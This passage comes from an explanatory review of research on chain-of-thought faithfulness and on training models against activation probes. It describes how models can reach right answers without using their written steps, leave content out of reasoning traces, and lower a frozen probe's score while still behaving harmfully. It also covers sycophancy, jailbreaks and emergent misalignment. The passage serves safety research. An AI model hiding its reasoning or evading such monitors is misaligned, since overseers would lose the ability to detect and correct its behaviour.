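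These objections rest on Byrnes's view that future AI will plan and learn by reinforcement, somewhat like a brain. He warns that they may not apply to language models, and he doesn't evaluate Ought's version. He is open to the argument that a language model can do only a limited amount of hidden thinking before it has to write something down. Whether that is true is an empirical question.

### What grading the steps achieved

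Two early studies compared grading reasoning steps with grading final answers. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school mathematics problems in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained wrong reasoning. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps, and needed less labelling.

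Uesato and colleagues got few reasoning errors only when they used step labels or a learned reward model that gave similar judgements. In their best results, the rate of wrong final answers fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the rate of faulty reasoning behind right answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found that step labels also improved final answers on harder competition problems. They trained a reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When choosing among 1,860 attempts at each problem, this model picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. Current language models far exceed these scores.

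The step labels in this second study trained only the grader, and the model that wrote the solutions stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that step labels produce a better grader, but not that they change how a model reasons. Uesato and colleagues did train the model that wrote the steps, but they measured whether the text was correct. Neither study tested whether the model used its written steps to reach its answer.

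### Traces from the wrong maze

If a model reaches its answers by following its written steps, training it on the wrong steps should ruin the answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30×30 grid. The model receives the walls, the start and the goal, then writes out a search of the maze followed by a path.

The search follows a standard algorithm called A\*, which scores each cell it reaches as

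f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm keeps a list of open cells, repeatedly takes the one with the lowest score and adds its neighbours to the list. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the neighbouring cell (1, 4) has g = 1 and h = 2. The trace records this as "create 1 4 c1 c2". A program can replay the whole trace and detect illegal steps, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was never open.

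Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some learned from paths alone and others from correct search traces followed by paths. For a third group, they randomly swapped the traces between mazes, so each training example contained a maze, a search trace from another maze, and the correct path for the first maze.

The training mazes came in two kinds, one without loops and one with randomly placed walls. The table shows the percentage of new mazes solved.

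| Training | No loops | No loops, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, yet they performed about as well as the other models or better. On random-wall mazes, they still did better when training began from different starting weights.

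In Caruana's driving experiment, shuffling the extra labels removed all their benefit. Swapped traces, by contrast, still contain general information about mazes. Consecutive entries concern nearby cells and the distances are consistent, so a model that learns to write them may learn how the grid works. The trace also gives the model many extra tokens to compute over before it starts the path. The swapped-trace experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

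Models trained on swapped traces may outperform those trained on correct traces partly because they finish properly more often. Across the tests, about a third of the traces from models trained on correct searches had formatting errors, compared with 10% and 4% for the two models trained on swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues report that models often kept writing up to the maximum length without reaching a solution. A model searching an unfamiliar maze has to keep track of it and can get lost, while a model writing an unrelated search doesn't have to keep track of the maze.

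Reinforcement learning then improved the paths without reliably improving the traces. For the model trained on correct searches of random-wall mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its right answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This share stayed at about 98% in the corresponding model for loop-free mazes, so the decline isn't inevitable. The model trained on swapped traces of loop-free mazes reached 99.5% accuracy but still produced no valid traces.

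The effect of swapped traces looks different in a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with these results:

| Training | No loops | No loops, long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

They call this largely consistent with their main findings, since the model solved 1.3% of loop-free mazes before fine-tuning and 98.0% after training on swapped traces. But training on paths alone did slightly better than that, and it also scored higher than training on swapped traces on four of the five test sets. Training on correct traces, however, brought a large gain on mazes with long corridors. On all three types of loop-free maze, every right answer from the model trained on correct traces had a valid trace.

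### Right answers after wrong facts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test with questions about short texts. One text lists the jobs of a man named Morus Hasratyan, including Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question is who else employed him while he was at the university. A correct trace states how the two periods relate and then repeats the relevant fact, the museum job. An incorrect trace gives the wrong relation and an irrelevant fact, but the training example still ends with the right answer.

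The table shows the percentage of right answers from two small language models on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping periods | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
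| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

No type of training was best in every case. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, scored 82.9% on overlapping periods when trained without traces, 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect ones.

Bhambri and colleagues report that right answers followed wrong traces on 25.7% of the questions about periods, 32.7% of those from web searches and 71.5% of those about stories. Some of these wrong traces may still have been useful. In one example, a model trained on correct traces named the wrong relation between the two periods but picked the right fact.

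Another example is harder to explain that way. A Llama model trained on incorrect traces wrote that the relevant fact was a job at an air force college in 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". It must have obtained the answer from the original text, because its trace didn't mention the museum. The scores for training on answers alone also show that most of these tasks don't need a trace.

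A trace that people can easily follow isn't necessarily the best one to train on. Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate several kinds of trace for the questions about periods. Training on long traces from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, gave the highest accuracy in all but one of the models tested. But people rated those traces 3.31 out of 5 for helping them understand the answer, compared with 4.86 for the short, correct traces.

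### Valid steps on familiar problems

Written steps matter more when a problem is too long to solve at once. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with generated word problems that require up to 23 operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. In one problem, a manatee has 18 of one organ, a salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has:

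1. The marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees.
2. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands.
3. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which leaves 16.
4. The marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which leaves 14.

A program checks that each step uses the right quantities and that the arithmetic is correct. If the model adds the number of manatees instead of glands in the third step, it still gets 16, since both numbers are 21. But the program marks the trace as invalid because the step uses the wrong quantity.

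Puduppully and colleagues trained transformers with 124 million weights from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The table shows the results for a model trained only on correct traces.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The second percentage is a share of the right answers, not of all problems. Within the training range, almost every right answer came with a valid trace. This was less often true on longer problems, even after twice as much training. On problems with 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces that came with right answers had no formatting or arithmetic errors, so a reader who checked the arithmetic without going back to the problem would have missed what was wrong.

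The team also trained models on damaged traces. In some, they scrambled the words and numbers of only the first few sentences. In others, they swapped whole traces between problems.

| Training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
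| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the last two models had learned almost nothing useful for problems with 20 operations. Training on swapped traces was slightly worse than training on no traces, unlike in the small maze models. Scrambled traces helped, although the program judged every one of them invalid. The scrambled part still contains the names and numbers from the original steps, and the later sentences may use them.

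Some features that look like planning also depend on the training traces. Earlier researchers noted that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign that the models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, 40% of the traces it generated had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on traces with only the necessary steps.

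They then gave the ordinary model familiar texts with a new question about an intermediate quantity. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question. The model had partly learned to continue to the usual end of the calculation, regardless of the question.

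### How these results fit together

A written step can affect the answer only if the model reads it, which it doesn't need to do when it can get the same information another way. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. A short calculation may fit into those layers, but a longer one is easier if the model can write down partial results and read them back, as in the theorems on step labels. This matches the results on word problems, where, with swapped traces, the models solved nearly all problems of up to four operations but only about 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen.

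The maze results may not contradict this, even though a path through a large maze is long, because the path is itself a series of written steps. Each move records the model's position before it chooses the next one, so the model may not need a valid search as well. The pretrained model learned to solve almost all loop-free mazes from paths alone. The swapped traces therefore probably made the task easier for the smaller models to learn in some way other than by supplying the steps of the solution.

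In both the maze and the word-problem studies, a single error makes the whole trace invalid, so counting invalid traces exaggerates how much of the written reasoning is wrong, especially in long traces. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each of 500 steps right, and the errors are independent, only about 61% of its traces will be valid. Some errors may also make no difference to the answer, such as an error in a part of the maze that the path never enters.

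Finally, a model's accuracy and the validity of its written steps can decline at different rates on unfamiliar problems. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on mazes whose correct traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in this range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its right answers had valid traces. On mazes whose correct traces had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its right answers had valid traces. Both studies suggest that checking traces on familiar problems is little help in predicting how reliable they will be on harder ones.

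None of these experiments examined the hidden activations. A model may work out the answer first and then write a valid derivation that it didn't use to get there. It may also reason correctly in its hidden layers while writing something else. Puduppully and colleagues state that their results don't measure whether a trace is a faithful record of the computation behind the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing one of them. In the manatee problem, they could replace the 16 organs per manatee with 15 and let the model continue. If it uses the altered step, it should answer 16, because 21 × 15 = 315 leaves 16 when divided by 23. If it still answers 14, it got the information from somewhere other than that step. The test would not show how the model produced the original number, which would require interventions on its activations.

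Training on written steps can also lead a network to learn a different method from the one those steps describe, as seems to have happened in the multiplication network that Bai and colleagues examined.

### Reasoning that isn't written down

In 2026, the most capable models need written steps for fewer problems than before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracks several properties that let people monitor AI systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some of these properties are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

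In one test, the models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models had been about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

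This weakens the argument that a language model can't do much without writing something down. Ought's proposal relies on small steps, but a written step that looks small may now involve a lot of hidden reasoning. Visible reasoning still helps on problems beyond this limit, but a monitor can't assume that the written steps were necessary or complete.

The trend seems to come partly from ordinary improvements in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a trace. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what appears in its trace. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects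 monitoring through traces to become harder as models improve.

AISI tested this control by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones, although sustaining it over tens of thousands of words was still difficult. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in normal use. Training can create a similar problem without any instruction, because penalising unwanted thoughts in reasoning traces can remove mentions of them without removing the behaviour.

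Other training can make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains models to preserve information about their output in the reasoning that comes before it. The method uses no labels for particular kinds of behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no specific monitor to learn to evade. On three sets of tests, it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour both from the written traces and from probes on the activations. The gain for probes suggests that a training target applied to the text can also change what information can be read from the hidden layers, but it does not show whether the model uses that information to decide what to do.

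## Can targets on internal activations change a model's behaviour without defeating the measurement?

Some traits are hard to judge from what a model writes. A false answer may be a lie or an honest mistake, and a model may behave well only because it has recognised a test. If a probe can detect such a trait in the activations, a designer can train the model to lower the probe's score, which makes the score a representation-level target. But the model may learn to lower the score while keeping the trait, and the designer can then no longer use the probe to detect it.

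### From a probe to a loss

Suppose a linear probe computes z = w·h + b from an activation vector h, and a positive z indicates a harmful answer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by a team from ETH Zurich and research institutes in Tübingen, turns this score into the loss

L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h_t)) + β·L_KL

The first term is zero when z is −1 or lower for every token of the model's answer. The second term, weighted by β, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's. Training includes no examples of good answers to harmful requests.

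At each step, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the loss applies to the activations of those answers. Because no gradient passes back through the choice of words, the loss changes the activations that accompany words already chosen and doesn't directly make harmful words less likely. In the harmfulness experiments the probe sits at layer 19, so the layers above it get no gradient from its score. The model's answers change only if those layers respond to the new activations by predicting different words.

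### A concept stored twice

A model with two activations, h = (h₁, h₂), shows how the score can fall while the behaviour stays the same. Let both activations encode the same concept, so that h is (1, 1) while the model writes a harmful answer and (0, 0) while it writes a harmless one. The probe z = 2h₁ − 1 uses only h₁, and the later layers use only h₂.

For a harmful answer, z is 1 and the loss is 2. The gradient with respect to (h₁, h₂) is (2, 0), so training lowers h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged. When the activations reach (0, 1), the loss is zero, but the later layers still receive the same h₂ and continue the harmful answer. A new probe fitted to h₂ would still detect the harmful answer.

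The model could also subtract 1 from h₁ on every input. Harmful answers then have activations of (0, 1) and a score of −1, while harmless ones have (−1, 0) and a score of −3. Both scores are below the old threshold of zero, so the probe no longer flags anything, although harmful answers still score higher. Researchers measure this ranking with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and here it stays at 1.

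If the designer refits the probe so that it uses h₂, the gradient lowers h₂ and the later layers lose their input. But the model might then encode the concept as the parity of two bits, with harmful answers as (1, 1) or (0, 0) and harmless ones as (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, while a later nonlinear layer can still recover the concept.

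### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of training against probes. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training, to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. Their probes were linear classifiers on layer 20 activations averaged over the answer. They used a separate text classifier to label which answers were toxic.

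The first method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The model generated five answers to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, Wehner and Fritz labelled the answer with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. As a baseline, they used the text classifier to choose the answers instead. No gradient passes through the probe, so this method is an outcome target whose labels come from inside the network.

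The second method was supervised fine-tuning on the text of 10,000 toxic comments, which the model learned to predict. Wehner and Fritz added λ times the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. This time the gradient passed through the probe, which they kept fixed. A developer might use this method to train a model on unfiltered data without making it more toxic.

The table shows the share of toxic answers and the AUC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, others fitted beforehand but held out, and new ones fitted afterwards.

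| Training | Toxic answers | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

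Before training, about 23% of the answers were toxic. All three versions of DPO reduced that share, and toxicity remained easier to detect when a probe had chosen the answers than when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to separate answers by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features those scores depend on. They didn't test this explanation.

Adding a probe to supervised fine-tuning hardly reduced toxicity, but toxicity remained detectable. The AUC of the single probe used in training fell from 0.974 to 0.942, and a new probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that most scores fell together, as in the example where h₁ falls on every input. Increasing the weight λ didn't help much. In a separate comparison that used ten probes in turn, 32–37% of answers were toxic for values of λ from 1 to 1,000, compared with 40% without a probe.

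These differences are small. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so 35% and 38% differ by three answers, and each kind of training had only one random seed. Toxicity is also visible in the text, which makes it an easy case. Wehner and Fritz add that they can't tell whether DPO removed toxic reasoning or changed only what the model wrote.

### Updating the probe as the model changes

The Zurich and Tübingen team compared frozen probes with probes it refitted after every model update. Each refit used the current model's activations on the same 1,500 labelled texts, half of them harmful. The team tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear ones, all of which had to give a low score.

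One model was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no safety training. The other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the team had removed the tendency to refuse. The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 dangerous requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the "forced opening" columns, the answer had to begin with a phrase that agrees to help.

| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, forced opening | Llama, direct | Llama, forced opening |
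|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| One probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The ordinary safety-trained Llama scored 0.09 on direct requests and 0.59 with a forced opening, so the 16 updated probes gave much better protection against forced openings. Against an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to the request, DPO with 750 pairs did best on Llama, at 0.03, and the 16 updated probes scored 0.07. None of the attacks took the probe training into account, and an attacker who knew about it might do better. Small differences are also unreliable, because the Llama model trained with one updated probe scored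 0.22 in this evaluation and 0.35 in another that used the same 40 requests.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the answers stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together across the fixed boundary, as in the two-coordinate example, and remained easy to separate. Updated linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so some ended up using a direction almost unrelated to their original one. Refitting the probe from scratch after each update gave broadly similar results, which suggests that the benefit comes from keeping the probe fitted to the model's current activations.

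### What the models wrote instead

Models trained with updated probes openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. The Llama model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with text about how a "bomb" can be an especially tasty dish, followed by a recipe for chicken fajitas. Another response, to a request for a plan to post fake customer reviews, introduced a strategy and then counted upwards from 1. Other answers looked like harmful programs but contained only placeholders. A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken or nearly empty text.

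All of these count as harmless, so a poor answer can still get a low harmfulness score. The team points out that a probe loss doesn't specify what a good response should be. The position of the loss may also contribute, because it pushes the activations at layer 19 away from those of harmful text, and the upper layers may then receive combinations they can't turn into sensible words. The models still answered harmless requests normally, refusing 6% or less of the questions in a test of innocent requests that sound dangerous.

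The honesty results were more coherent. The team trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, against probes for dishonesty. They then tested it on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. One prompt was a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained version insisted that the animal was real.

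The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with a set of linear probes. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team used the same 100 prompts to choose among up to 30 saved versions of each model and to measure the chosen version's honesty. It reported the most honest version that had kept its general abilities. For harmfulness, it chose versions on one set of requests and tested them on another.

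### Can new probes still find the trait?

New linear probes worked about as well after training as before. For harmfulness, their AUC was 0.85–0.90 in the models trained with updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99. Both concepts therefore remained in a form that linear probes can use, unlike the concept in the parity example.

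The loss pushed the activations to look harmless on the model's own answers, but the new probes were tested on prepared texts, some of them harmful. A model can stop writing harmful text and still represent harm when it reads some. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a new probe would catch a harmful answer that the probes used in training had missed.

What the probe detects also matters. In one case, a trained Llama model turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". On the MASK prompts, where the team measured the gain in honesty, a probe's AUC was only 0.73 in the original model and 0.69–0.72 after training, so training preserved a measurement that was already weak.

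The new behaviour was also easy to undo. After the team fine-tuned its Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary safety-trained Llama stayed at about 0.12. The probe-trained models started from a version that complied with harmful requests, and the team suggests that further training may override the small update that changed this. By contrast, an attack that removes the activation direction associated with refusal barely affected the probe-trained models, probably because they didn't rely on refusing.

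Neither probe study intervened on the activations to find out whether the model's answers depended on the trait the probe detects.

### Matching the activations from a cleaner prompt

A target on activations can come from the same model in a situation where it already behaves well, rather than from a detector. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2, with a wrapped version in which the user first says they like the wrong answer. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with such a user, and a jailbreak is a wrapper that gets a model to obey a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

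Their activation consistency training minimises

average over layers l and tokens t of ‖h_(t,l)(wrapped) − h⁰_(t,l)(clean)‖²

where h⁰ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable. In the two-coordinate example, this loss would give both h₁ and h₂ a target, so the model couldn't reduce it to zero by changing one copy and keeping the other. The designer doesn't need to know which direction represents sycophancy either.

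Irpan and colleagues first simulated perfect training with activation patching, replacing the activations for the wrapped prompt with those for the clean one at every layer and every prompt token. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%. Some of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes. The model could also still attend to the user's suggestion while it wrote the answer, after the patching had stopped.

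Training brought the same model to 64%, a gain about two-fifths as large as the one from patching. It covered fewer tokens than patching, and it moved the activations closer together without making them identical.

An outcome target, by comparison, trains the model to give the same written answer to the wrapped prompt as to the clean one. It worked about as well as the activation target against sycophancy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the outcome target cut the success rate of jailbreaks to 5.7%, compared with 38.1% for the activation target. But the model trained with the outcome target answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 88.3% for the model trained with the activation target.

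Irpan and colleagues also found that the two targets produced similar resistance to sycophancy through different internal changes. In Gemma 3 4B, training on the written answers moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, and training on the activations hardly reduced the loss on the written answers. They had expected the activation target, which constrains the computation more directly, to be either too hard to train or far more effective, but report that they were wrong.

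The method requires the model to behave well on the clean prompt. If the model answers a harmful request even without a wrapper, consistency training would teach it to answer the wrapped version too. The jailbreak experiments included only requests that the model had refused in their clean form.

### Making "self" and "other" more alike

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) also matches activations between prompts, but here one prompt refers to the model itself and the other to somebody else. For example, a pair might ask which room you would look in for a key and which room Sam would look in. Training minimises a distance D(A_self, A_other) between the activations the two prompts produce. The idea is that a model that represents other people's interests much like its own should be less inclined to deceive them.

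The study applied this to three language models, with five random seeds each, and tested every trained copy on 250 versions of a scenario that gives the model a chance to deceive. It also measured the distance between self and other activations across all hidden layers, to see whether the overlap had spread beyond where the loss applied.

That measurement shows whether the target changed the activations as intended, but not whether the change affects deception. The model might answer differently because it confuses the two people in the scenario, or because fine-tuning disrupted its ability to plan a lie. A stronger test would be to restore the original difference between the self and other activations in the trained model and see whether the deception returns. The target also has a limit, because a useful assistant must be able to tell its own situation from someone else's.

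### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A designer can also make a concept unavailable while the model learns something else. Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow task starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Concept ablation fine-tuning first finds directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. During training, it removes those directions from every activation vector, using the same projection that researchers use to test whether a network depends on a concept.

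*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used this kind of projection during fine-tuning to remove a small set of directions associated with the model's persona on every pass through the network. Broad misalignment fell from about 28% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. That control may be too weak, because the model probably uses random directions less than the persona directions, and the study didn't test removing other directions that the model uses as heavily.

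In the same study, adding the directions to the activations of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned caused broad misalignment, which increased with the amount added. Applying the projection to the weight gradients instead of the activations did not change the outcome of fine-tuning. Presumably the model already had these directions, so other weights could still learn to use them.

This method has no score for the model to lower, so the only gradient comes from the narrow task. If the model can learn that task without the deleted directions, there is little pressure to rebuild them, but some may remain. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised a model for strengthening a fixed set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour. Across six fine-tuning tasks, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the task. When fine-tuning continued for long enough, the misalignment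 came back, apparently through other features or layers. In the two-coordinate example, this would be like the model gradually learning to use h₂ after h₁ is blocked.

### The dispute over training on internals

Many people who work on AI safety think developers shouldn't train on internal measurements at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, and *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his argument. A model produces an output X by some method M, and a technique T lets people analyse M. Mowshowitz's rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." He argues that people need T to find out when the model is misbehaving, and that training on T teaches the model to defeat it, especially where people most need it to work.

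Byrnes agrees with this for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he describes a possible exception based on the human brain. People feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy, so a belief can trigger a reward. In his account, this reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs improve separately by predicting the world. The measurement reads the beliefs but doesn't train them, so nothing directly pushes them to become unreadable.

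In a later correction, Byrnes adds that if such a system happens to find a way to deceive that doesn't trigger the alarm, the reward will make it deceive that way more often. A language model also doesn't keep beliefs and desires in separate parts that developers can train independently.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for more research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He was responding partly to criticism of Goodfire, a company that wants to use interpretability to predict what a model will learn from each piece of data and then adjust the training. Nanda doesn't know whether developers of the most capable models should adopt such methods. But some goals may be much easier to specify using a model's internals, such as getting it to do something for the right reasons and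 not only because it knows that people are watching.

He also points out that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy. Developers already do this with outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason why doing it with activations must be worse. He thinks it is still an open question whether interpretability works well enough as a final check to justify giving up training on activations to protect it, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector.

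One critic replied to Nanda's essay that this misses the main point, which is to keep a detector that training hasn't touched. If a model is trained on its behaviour, people can still check its written reasoning and then its activations. If training has already used the activations and the bad behaviour seems to be gone, the model may only have learned to hide it, and there is nothing further inside to check. The critic also warned that companies will adopt a useful method unless someone first proves that it causes concealment. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many measurements, so nonlinear probes or other tools may still work if training breaks linear probes.

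Nanda considers some methods riskier than others. He is most hopeful about cases where the model has an acceptable alternative, such as learning a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution, so the intervention only has to be harder to get around than the alternative is to learn. He took part in the original work on concept ablation fine-tuning and says the method "seems to somewhat work".

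He is more worried about refitting a probe throughout training. When a frozen probe fails, a new probe may still be able to read the concept, but repeated refitting puts pressure on every form of the concept that a probe can read. The Zurich and Tübingen results, which came out later the same year, partly support this. As he expected, frozen probes failed while new probes still worked afterwards, and refitted probes were more effective. But new probes still worked after refitting too. When the team fitted the probes from scratch each time, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers.

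The harmfulness training lasted only 50 updates and the honesty training 30, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Byrnes and Mowshowitz are concerned with much heavier pressure on capable models, and with traits that don't show in the text. People can still check for harmfulness and toxicity by reading the answers, but for a hidden trait the new probe might be the only check, and fitting it would require reliably labelled examples of the trait.
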